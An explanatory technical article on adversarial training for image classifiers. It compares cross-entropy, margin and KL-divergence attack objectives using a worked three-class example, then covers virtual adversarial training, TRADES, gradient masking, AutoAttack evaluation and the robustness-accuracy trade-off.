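# Hard-example mining in adversarial training: search objectives that combine loss and prediction change

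## How adversarial training chooses a perturbation, and why a higher loss may leave the prediction unchanged

Adversarial training is a method for making classifiers, chiefly image classifiers, harder to fool. A neural network that labels ordinary photographs well will often mislabel them after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. During adversarial training, an algorithm alters each input, within a small allowed range, to harm the current model's performance as much as possible, and the model learns to give the right label anyway.

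Adversarial training usually searches for a perturbation that raises cross-entropy, a loss that increases as the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. But confidence can fall a long way without changing the answer, so the search may return an altered input that the model still labels correctly and miss a nearby one that it would get wrong. To address this, some methods add a measure of how far the prediction has moved to the search objective. Others sort the inputs after the search and concentrate training on the hard ones. Whether these methods justify the accuracy they lose on unaltered data is a separate question.

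### The min-max problem

Let x be an input, y its true class and η the perturbation added to x. A classifier f gives an input one score per class (the logits) and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The search is limited to the perturbation ball, the set of all x + η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. The inputs in the ball depend on the norm used to measure size. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

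Ideally one would choose the model's weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of ( max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of err(x + η, y) )

where err is the 0-1 error, equal to 1 if the classifier gets x + η wrong and to 0 if it gets it right. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe this as a game between two players with exactly opposed aims: an attacker who picks η to raise the error and a defender who picks θ to lower it.

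Gradient methods cannot optimize the 0-1 error directly. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries between classes, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and gives a search no direction. Practitioners therefore replace it with a smooth loss, nearly always cross-entropy (CE), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. Robey and colleagues trace this version of adversarial training to a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, and many later methods start from it.

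The algorithm uses CE both as the search objective, which it maximizes over the ball to pick η, and as the training loss, which it minimizes over the weights once η is fixed. The two functions need not be the same.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name goes uphill when an attacker uses it. It runs as follows.

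1. Start at the clean input, or at a random point of the ball.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the search objective with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign: η ← η + α · sign(∇L).
4. If η has left the ball, project it back. For an ℓ∞ ball this means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε; for an ℓ2 ball it means shrinking η to length ε.
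5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the result.

Using the sign of the gradient in step 3 suits the ℓ∞ ball, which limits each coordinate separately, so the loss rises fastest when every coordinate changes by the full amount allowed. In an ℓ2 ball, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α. A single signed step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats FGSM as a minimum test, since a model that fails it is not robust in any useful sense, and PGD as its substantially stronger extension. Robey and colleagues train with common settings of ten steps of size 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. Four such steps are enough to get from the centre to the surface, which leaves six for moving along it. Each step requires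 a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten-step training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

An example from the appendix of the same paper is small enough to follow by hand. Inputs have two coordinates, there are three classes, and the scores are (−x2, −x1, x1). The clean input is (0, −1), its true class is 1, and the ball has ℓ2 radius 0.8. After a perturbation (η1, η2) the scores are

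(1 − η2, −η1, η1).

Raising η2 lowers the score of the true class. Increasing η1 raises the score of class 3 and lowers the score of class 2, and decreasing it does the reverse. At the clean input, the scores are (1, 0, 0), the probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and CE is 0.551.

We now run PGD on CE from the clean input with α = 0.2. The gradient is (0, 0.424), so the search moves straight up and reaches (0, 0.8) after four steps. A fifth step would reach (0, 1.0), but projection returns it to (0, 0.8), and the search stays there. CE has risen by about three quarters, from 0.551 to 0.970, but the scores are (0.2, 0, 0), so the classifier still predicts class 1.

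The search correctly found (0, 0.8), the point in the ball where CE is highest, and other starting points lead there too. The ball also contains (0.566, 0.566), where the scores are (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) and the prediction is class 3. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a perturbation that raises the loss without changing the predicted class a pseudo-attack.

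At (0, 0.8), the class probabilities are 0.379, 0.310 and 0.310, with the true class listed first. The true class's probability has fallen a lot, but the other two classes have gained equally and neither overtakes it, so the prediction is unchanged. At (0.566, 0.566), the probabilities are 0.399, 0.147 and 0.455. The true class has a slightly higher probability here, but the prediction changes because the third class has most of the remaining probability. CE depends only on the true class's probability, so it is higher at (0, 0.8), even though the prediction changes only at (0.566, 0.566).

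### Where cross-entropy stops being a good stand-in

One reason to use CE in place of the 0-1 error is that CE divided by log 2 is an upper bound on that error. If the classifier gets an input wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one. The true class then has probability at most one half, so CE is at least log 2, about 0.693, and dividing it by log 2 gives at least 1. For a correctly classified input, the 0-1 error is 0 and CE is never negative, so the bound holds there too. A defender who reduces CE therefore also lowers the maximum possible error.

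Robey and colleagues argue mainly that an attacker who raises an upper bound on the classification error may not raise the error itself, because the bound can increase while the error stays the same. This argument needs no experiment. They conclude that the defender should minimize an upper bound on the error, while the attacker should maximize a quantity that tracks the error directly.

With K classes, a prediction is always correct if its CE is below log 2 and always wrong if its CE is above log K, since a true class with probability under 1/K must have some rival above it. Between these values, the prediction can be correct or wrong. For three classes this range runs from 0.693 to 1.099, and the CE values of both perturbed points above fall inside it. The upper end is 2.303 for ten classes and 6.908 for a thousand. Robey and colleagues give a second example, with two predictions near opposite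 ends of the range. In the first, every class has probability close to 1/K and the true class is narrowly ahead. In the second, two classes have about one half each and the true class is narrowly behind. With ten classes, the first has a CE near 2.3 and the second near 0.69, so a search that maximizes CE would choose the first, even though its prediction is correct. They add that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the error is zero, but this is true only if the number of classes can grow, since a correct prediction never has a CE above log K.

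If the search finds the highest CE in the ball and training brings that maximum below log 2, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction, whichever point the search returned. The claim by Robey and colleagues that the substitution voids all guarantees is therefore too strong if read as a claim about exact solutions. In practice, neither condition holds. PGD on a deep network finds a high point that may not be the highest, and even the best CIFAR-10 models leave a quarter or more of test inputs open to attack. While the loss is in the undecided range, it matters which point the search picks.

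On real networks the effect is much milder than in the example. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 46.74% against ten-step PGD on CE and 43.64% against a ten-step search for misclassification itself. A three-point difference is enough to change the ranking of competing methods, but on most inputs either both searches make the model fail or neither does.

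### Margin and KL divergence

The search could instead maximize the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier gets the input wrong. Robey and colleagues prove that, for every classifier, if the ball contains an adversarial example, the point of highest margin is one. They build a training method called BETA on this result. The margin and CE have no simple relation. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) faces the same difficulty because it defines a successful attack by the margin but optimizes CE, and the softmax and the number of competing classes prevent a tractable formula for converting one to the other.

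The other quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If p is the prediction on the clean input and q the prediction on the altered one, then

KL(p, q) = sum over classes k of p_k · log(p_k / q_k).

A disagreement term measures how far the prediction has moved from where it started. The most common one is the KL divergence between the starting and current predictions, which is zero when the two give every class the same probability and positive otherwise. A combined objective adds a disagreement term, weighted by λ, to a loss or a margin, for instance CE + λ · KL.

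The table gives these quantities for the three-class example at the clean input and at four points on the edge of the ball.

| Perturbation (η1, η2) | CE | KL from clean | CE + KL | Margin | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), clean | 0.551 | 0 | 0.551 | −1.000 | 1 |
| (0, 0.8), highest CE | 0.970 | 0.079 | 1.049 | −0.200 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.693), about the highest CE + KL | 0.952 | 0.107 | 1.058 | 0.093 | 3 |
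| (0.566, 0.566), highest margin | 0.920 | 0.128 | 1.048 | 0.131 | 3 |
| (0, −0.8), opposite to the CE attack | 0.286 | 0.073 | 0.359 | −1.800 | 1 |

CE falls from the second row to the fourth, while the margin rises. In this part of the ball, increasing the loss moves the search away from the inputs that fool the classifier.

The bottom row shows the problem with using KL alone. At (0, −0.8) the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.752, up from 0.576 at the start, yet KL is 0.073, almost as high as at the point of highest CE. KL does not depend on the true label, so a prediction that moves towards the right answer can score as high as one that moves away from it. Very close to the clean input, a small step and its exact opposite have nearly the same KL. The highest KL in this ball lies near (0.75, 0.28), or its mirror image at −0.75, and the class does change there, but by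 a margin of only about 0.03. Maximising KL changed the class here because the two rival classes were the easiest to move. With another arrangement of scores, the easiest move could have been harmless.

With both terms weighted equally, the combined objective is highest near (0.4, 0.693), where the model predicts class 3. This illustrates why the two terms are combined. CE directs the search away from the true label, and KL favours a point where one rival class pulls ahead. However, CE + KL is only slightly higher at the successful point (1.058) than at the failed one (1.049), and the failed point still scores above the point of highest margin (1.048).

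Whether maximizing the combined objective changes the prediction depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0.1 the objective is 0.978 at (0, 0.8) and 0.962 at (0.4, 0.693), so the search again chooses a perturbation that leaves the prediction unchanged. The maximum stays exactly at (0, 0.8) until λ reaches about 0.41, then moves sideways, and crosses into class 3 only when λ passes about 0.57. These thresholds are specific to this classifier and this radius, and a deep network would have different ones at every input. Adding a disagreement term therefore makes a change of prediction more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Using the margin as the objective guarantees a change whenever one is possible and the search finds the maximum.

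### Two meanings of "hard example"

Hard-example mining comes from object detection. A photograph yields a few regions that contain an object and thousands of background regions, most of which a detector easily rejects. Training on all of them wastes effort on the easy ones, so developers began collecting the regions that the current detector got wrong, or on which its loss was highest, and training on those.

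In adversarial training, hard-example mining can mean choosing the hardest point around a single input or choosing the hardest inputs in the data. PGD makes the first choice, which the table above covers, but the second is closer to the original sense. A second input to the same three-class classifier, (0, −2), is also of class 1. Its clean scores are (2, 0, 0), and the highest margin anywhere in its ball is −0.869, so no perturbation of size 0.8 can change the prediction, however thorough the search. This input is easy, while (0, −1) is hard. A method that mines the data would give (0, −1) more weight in the training loss or spend more search steps on it. Wei and colleagues describe MART, a training method from 2020, as hard-example reweighting in this sense.

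The search objective affects which inputs the selection rule treats as hard. If the search around (0, −1) maximizes only cross-entropy, it returns a point that the classifier gets right, and a rule that selects inputs by whether the attack succeeded will treat (0, −1) as easy.

### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation in the ball produces a wrong prediction. Evaluators can't check every point in the ball, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack may lower it. In the three-class example, if the test set contains only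 the input (0, −1), measured robust accuracy is 100% under PGD on CE and 0% under a search on the margin.

The most common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ ball of ε = 8/255. The common attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four that an input must survive in full. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

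- Auto-PGD on the loss, a form of PGD that sets its own step size;
- targeted Auto-PGD, which climbs a rescaled margin towards one chosen wrong class at a time;
- targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary;
- Square, a random search that needs the model's outputs and no gradients.

The four attacks can give very different results. In the same paper, a face-recognition network with a privacy defence called MID keeps 88.8% accuracy under Square, so it would seem robust if Square were the only test, but it keeps less than 1% under either form of Auto-PGD.

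The opposite failure, gradient masking, is more deceptive because the model's gradients mislead the attack, so weak attacks overstate the model's robustness. If all the scores in the three-class example are multiplied by 1,000, every prediction in the ball stays the same, and the input is as vulnerable as before. But the probability of class 1 at the clean input now rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of CE rounds to zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. A search on the margin avoids this problem. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* mentions defensive distillation, which was supposed to cut attack success to 0.5% until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it completely in 2017 with an attack that used a substitute for the margin.

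Evaluators look for signs that an attack has overstated a model's robustness. An attack without gradients should do worse than one with them, and examples made on a different model should do worse than examples made on the target. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of training with one-step attacks, reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. FAB and Square found nothing that Auto-PGD had missed, which the study treats as a good sign. The results in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) are more mixed. Their model, whose internal state starts at random, keeps 76.63% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models and 81.81% under Square, so Square does worse, as expected. But the model keeps only 70.59% against perturbations made on an unrelated ResNet-50,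 which means an attack made without access to the model did better than one with full access. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues say that stronger attacks may reduce accuracy further. The 76.63% should not be compared with results for non-random models.

Those results are on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers a model's figure when someone finds a better attack. In 2026 the top entry for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 is still a 2024 model by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a very large network (a WideResNet-94-16) trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the CIFAR-10 data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same group first in June 2026, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

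Bunzel instead names MeanSparse, a modification of the Bartoldson network, as the most robust model, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. RobustBench, which ranks MeanSparse second, also records a score of 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. Such corrections can be large. A 2021 model built on differential equations drops from 71.28% to 64.20% once the evaluation includes perturbations made on a related model.

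### The price in clean accuracy

An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and papers seldom report the size of that drop because they tend to compare robust models with each other. Bunzel compared the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of the undefended networks. More than half of the matches are approximate because nobody has published an undefended result for the exact network, but the approximation doesn't explain the drop, which is 7.92 points across the 41 exact matches. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the mean drop is 17.47 points.

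The drop in clean accuracy varies widely between models, from 15.76 points to 0.11, and the leaderboard's top models have moved closer to ordinary accuracy with bigger networks and more data. Even compared with these models, an ensemble can trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy. One that combines a robust network with an ordinary one reaches 95.23% clean accuracy, 1.55 points above the leading model, but its robust accuracy is 5.65 points lower.

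Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues in which the trade-off is inherent, and later work arguing that better definitions or training procedures could reconcile the two. The three-class example shows how a conflict can arise. To make the classifier robust at (0, −1), training must make it assign the whole ball around that point to class 1, including (0.566, −0.434), which it now assigns to class 3. This reduces accuracy if real class-3 inputs occur there, because the classifier will misclassify them even without an attack. A search for prediction-changing points will emphasize such points more than a search on CE would.

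## Searching for disagreement alone: virtual adversarial training and TRADES

In the three-class example, KL was almost as high at a harmless point as at the point of highest cross-entropy, because KL does not depend on the true label. Two well-known training methods still search by maximizing KL. Virtual adversarial training does so because it must work on unlabeled inputs. TRADES, a common baseline alongside plain PGD training in papers on robust image classifiers, does so to weigh accuracy and robustness separately.

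### A search that needs no label

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for lowering ordinary test error when only some of the training images have labels. A good classifier should give nearly the same prediction to nearby inputs, and this can be checked without labels. For each input, the method looks for the perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε that changes the prediction most, as measured by KL, and adds that KL to the training loss. Labelled inputs also contribute the usual CE. The method is called "virtual" because the model's current prediction stands in for the missing label.

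A search on CE can start at the clean input and follow the gradient. A search on KL can't, because its gradient there is exactly zero. Let p be the prediction on the clean input and q(η) the prediction after a perturbation η, so that q(0) = p. Then

KL(p, q(η)) = sum over k of p_k · log p_k − sum over k of p_k · log q_k(η).

Only the last sum depends on η. Its gradient at η = 0 is the sum of p_k · ∇q_k / q_k, which reduces to the sum of the ∇q_k because q_k = p_k there. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The KL is lowest at the clean input.

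The second derivatives don't vanish. Differentiating log q_k twice gives ∇²q_k / q_k minus the product of ∇log q_k with itself. Weighted by p_k and summed, the first part cancels for the same reason as before, and the second leaves the matrix

F = sum over k of p_k · (∇log q_k)(∇log q_k)ᵀ, taken at η = 0.

For small perturbations, therefore,

KL(p, q(η)) ≈ ½ ηᵀFη.

F is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input. ηᵀFη is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change as the input moves along η, with each class weighted by its probability. In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the perturbations εu and −εu maximize ηᵀFη, where u is the unit leading eigenvector of F.

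For the three-class classifier at (0, −1), F is diagonal with entries 0.424 and 0.244, so u points sideways, at right angles to the CE gradient, which pointed straight up. Moving the full 0.8 along u gives a KL of 0.134, close to the quadratic approximation's 0.136. The scores are then (1, −0.8, 0.8), and the classifier still predicts class 1. The perturbation that truly maximizes KL, near (0.75, 0.28), changes the predicted class. It points slightly upward because a move up changes the prediction more than an equal move down, whereas the quadratic approximation gives both moves the same KL.

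### Finding the eigenvector cheaply

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so F has more than nine million entries, and the computation needed to find its eigenvectors directly grows with the cube of the number of pixel values. Miyato and colleagues instead use power iteration, which starts with a random direction d and repeatedly multiplies it by F and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along u more than any other part, so d turns towards u. In the three-class example, if d starts 45 degrees from u, it is 30 degrees away after one round and 18 degrees away after two.

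The algorithm computes the product Fd without computing F. Close to the clean input, the gradient of KL at a small displacement ξd is about ξFd, so one backward pass there gives the product. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to one millionth and found that one round of power iteration was enough on their benchmarks. Training then takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

The random start affects which point the search reaches as well as how fast it gets there. Suppose we run one round and scale the result to length 0.8. Starting from the direction (0.707, 0.707), we get (0.69, 0.40), where the model predicts class 3. Starting from (0.707, −0.707), we get (0.69, −0.40), where the prediction is still correct and CE has dropped from 0.551 to 0.481. The approximation gives both points the same KL.

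Even so, the direction is far better than a random one. With ten classes, F has at most nine directions out of 3,072 in which KL rises to second order, and nearly all of a random perturbation's length lies in the others. Miyato and colleagues compared their method with a version that skips power iteration and uses the random perturbation directly. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones. With all 50,000 labels, it was 6.67% with neither perturbation, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with virtual adversarial ones.

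These are errors on unaltered images, so searching for disagreement raised clean accuracy here. But Miyato and colleagues chose ε to give the lowest clean error and did not test whether the models withstood a strong attack. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) aim for similar smoothness without a search, by penalising the model's input derivatives according to an estimate of the data's density. Wei and colleagues' structured confidence perturbation uses the leading eigenvector of F directly for adversarial training.

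### How TRADES divides the error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin with an identity. If some point in the ball fools the classifier, then either the classifier gets the clean input wrong or it gets the clean input right and a class boundary lies within ε. They call the share of inputs in the first situation the natural error and the share in the second the boundary error, so

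robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The input (0, −1) of the three-class example counts towards the boundary error, and (0, −2) counts towards neither.

Lowering either the natural error or the boundary error can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues divide a line into intervals of length ε whose true classes alternate. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a decision boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%. Which classifier is better depends on how much weight the user gives to each type of error.

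Neither the natural error nor the boundary error has a useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace both with smooth losses. With two classes, the classifier can output a single score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted class. The natural error becomes a loss on f(x) · y, where y is 1 or −1. The boundary error becomes the same kind of loss on f(x) · f(x′), maximized over the altered inputs x′ in the ball. This product is negative when x and x′ fall on different sides of the boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two terms together, after a transformation of the first, give an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution.

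The proof covers two classes. For more, they carry the form over as a heuristic, which gives the TRADES training loss:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL(f(x), f(x′)).

The original TRADES paper writes β as 1/λ and the second term as a cross-entropy between the two predictions. This cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence by the entropy of the clean prediction, which stays constant during the search. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) points out that cross-entropy with a fixed label is also a KL divergence, from the label to the prediction. Plain adversarial training pulls the altered prediction directly toward the label, while TRADES pulls the clean prediction toward the label and the altered prediction toward the clean one.

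### The search and the effect of β

TRADES searches using KL alone, so the gradient is again zero at the clean input, and signed gradient steps started there would never move. The algorithm therefore first adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 to each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, it then takes ten signed gradient steps of size 0.007 to increase the KL, projecting back to an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

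Near the clean input, the gradient of KL is about F times the noise, so the first step is one round of power iteration, except that it takes the sign of each entry instead of rescaling the vector. After this step, the perturbation is seven times as large as the noise, and the remaining steps follow the true KL instead of its quadratic approximation. Later experiments keep this training loss and change only the search, which uses CE, the margin or a guided attack instead.

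Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β and attacked each model with 20-step PGD. Results for seven of the values are below.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points of robust accuracy and loses 5 of clean accuracy. Within that range, the step from 4 to 5 adds 0.39 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.18 of clean accuracy.

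A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, trained with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.43% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) and used it on the same model, which reduced its robust accuracy to 53.08%. The model's accuracy was 59.43% under Square, AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, and lower under the gradient-based attacks, so this model shows no sign of gradient masking.

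The 2018 model by Madry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy in the same evaluation, so TRADES has 9 points more robust accuracy and about 2 points less clean accuracy. But a 2020 model by Leslie Rice and colleagues, also in the evaluation, scores slightly higher than TRADES on both measures, with 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy. They used plain PGD training on a wider network and stopped before it overfitted. Early stopping and network size can evidently matter as much as the KL term, and the 2019 comparison did not separate their effects.

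### Inputs the model already gets wrong

On a correctly classified input, any change of class is an error, so a search for disagreement is a search for errors even without the label. If the clean prediction is wrong, a change of class may not be an error. According to *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), TRADES generates the input whose predicted distribution differs most from that of the clean input, whereas plain adversarial training generates the most adversarial input.

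Suppose the input (0, −1), which the classifier assigns to class 1, belongs to class 3. At the KL maximum near (−0.75, 0.28), the prediction is class 2, which is also wrong. At its mirror image near (0.75, 0.28), the probability of class 3 has risen from 0.212 to 0.456, so the attack has corrected the prediction. The search can reach either maximum, depending on the starting noise. The KL term in the training loss then pulls the clean and altered predictions together, which at (0.75, 0.28) moves the altered prediction away from the right answer. With only two classes, any change of class on a misclassified input is a correction, whatever the starting noise.

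The theory allows for this only loosely. The boundary error counts only correctly classified inputs near a boundary, while the label-free term that replaces it counts all inputs near a boundary. The bound still holds because the extra inputs can only raise it, but training then minimizes a quantity that includes harmless prediction changes.

This matters most when the model gets many training inputs wrong while the KL term makes up a large share of the loss. Most errors occur early, and *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs, so the damage then is probably small. It could be larger on data with many classes, where errors persist for longer.

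Zhang and colleagues note that because the KL term needs no label, it can also use unlabelled images, as in virtual adversarial training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) extends the loss to such images by training the model to match an ordinarily trained model's predictions on them.

### Training runs that only look robust

TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method that also penalised the distance between a model's outputs on clean and altered inputs. Researchers abandoned logit pairing after finding that it could produce gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues stressed that logit pairing uses the label in its search and then penalises a squared distance, while TRADES searches on the same quantity that it penalises. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found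 that TRADES can also produce gradient masking.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings (β = 3, batches of 256 images, a learning rate of 0.1) and different random seeds. Two of the runs came out like this:

| Run | Clean (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | Square (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

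The unstable run has higher clean and PGD accuracy than the regular run, so anyone who selects a model by those two figures will choose it. But its accuracy under AutoAttack is about half that of the regular run. Square succeeds against it far more often than PGD does, which is the classic sign of gradient masking.

Li and colleagues count a run as unstable when PGD accuracy exceeds Square accuracy by at least 8 points. With the settings above, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. At β = 1, all 10 runs were unstable at each batch size (128, 256 and 512). At β = 6, 1 of 10 was unstable at batch size 128 and none at the larger sizes. Smaller learning rates reduced instability at β = 3 but not at β = 1. On CIFAR-10, only 1 run in 6 was unstable at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6. Lowering the learning rate during training, as most practitioners do, didn't prevent instability. On CIFAR-100 at β = 1,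 the three runs that did this averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

The low-β results in the 2019 table are therefore harder to trust than the high-β results. The table reports only PGD accuracy, which is most likely to be misleading when β is low. Most of the runs were probably sound because they used CIFAR-10, but we can't tell which ones from PGD accuracy.

During unstable epochs, Li and colleagues found that the model was more accurate on the altered training images than on the clean ones, so the perturbations were making the images easier to classify. They explain that the search increases the same divergence that the weight update decreases, and no label constrains the prediction at the altered input, so the model can learn to defeat this particular search by making its gradients useless. In support, the gradient of the KL term spiked in the batches where the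 instability began, while the gradient of the CE term stayed fairly steady.

A similar symptom accompanies catastrophic overfitting, in which a model training on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA* that accuracy under the one-step attack can then exceed clean accuracy. They also tracked the TRADES KL divergence as a possible warning signal, but it reacted later than direct comparisons of gradients at neighbouring points. The unstable TRADES runs used ten-step searches, so extra steps alone don't rule out this kind of failure.

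Li and colleagues propose a repair for unstable runs. At the end of each epoch, they measure how far the attack is from converging by computing how much the loss at the attacked point could still rise within the ball if the loss were linear. When this value passes a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which forces a large weight update and usually moves the model out of the bad region. They took the idea from runs that recovered on their own after a similarly large update. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, the repaired runs averaged 52.90% clean accuracy and 19.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.24% and 12.92% without the repair. Regular runs averaged 53.42% and 20.09%.

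### Repairing the disagreement term

Apart from masking, the KL term can reduce clean accuracy through the weight update. TRADES differentiates this term through both predictions, so the update moves the altered prediction towards the clean one and also the clean prediction towards the altered one. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* that moving the clean prediction corrupts a good representation to match a bad one.

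They tested this on a loss that penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of the clean and altered inputs. For more than 40% of the weights, the gradient of this penalty opposed the gradient of the classification loss. The conflict grew when the penalty only moved the clean representation towards the altered one, and eased when it only moved the altered representation towards the clean one. To reduce the conflict, they use a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as a constant during the update. Virtual adversarial training has always held the clean prediction fixed in the same way when it updates the weights.

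The other fault Waseda and colleagues found is in batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. Clean and altered images have different statistics, so a layer that processes both learns a mixture that suits neither. They therefore give each kind its own normalization layers during training and share all other weights. With the layers for altered images, their finished CIFAR-10 model has 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Switching to the layers for clean images, with every other weight unchanged, changes these figures to 92.84% and 1.98%.

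The stop-gradient and the separate layers work best together. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the loss with neither change gave 82.93% clean accuracy and 46.50% AutoAttack accuracy. Adding only the stop-gradient lowered both slightly, to 82.47% and 45.21%. Adding only the separate layers raised them to 84.35% and 47.96%, and adding both changes raised them to 85.51% and 49.30%. Waseda and colleagues report that TRADES has the same two problems and improves significantly with the same asymmetric treatment.

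Their full method, AR-AT, adds several smaller changes. The table gives clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second, at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 83.77 / 42.42 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 55.82 / 19.50 | 59.83 / 23.94 |
| TRADES | 81.25 / 48.54 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 57.61 / 26.88 |
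| AR-AT | 87.82 / 49.02 | 90.89 / 50.77 | 67.51 / 23.38 | 72.51 / 24.18 |

Compared with TRADES, AR-AT gains between 6.5 and 15 points of clean accuracy, while its robust accuracy ranges from half a point higher to 2.7 points lower. Much of the clean accuracy loss in TRADES is therefore unnecessary for its level of robustness. AR-AT searches by maximising CE with the label, and uses disagreement only in the training loss. Its results therefore support penalising disagreement, but are not evidence for searching for it.

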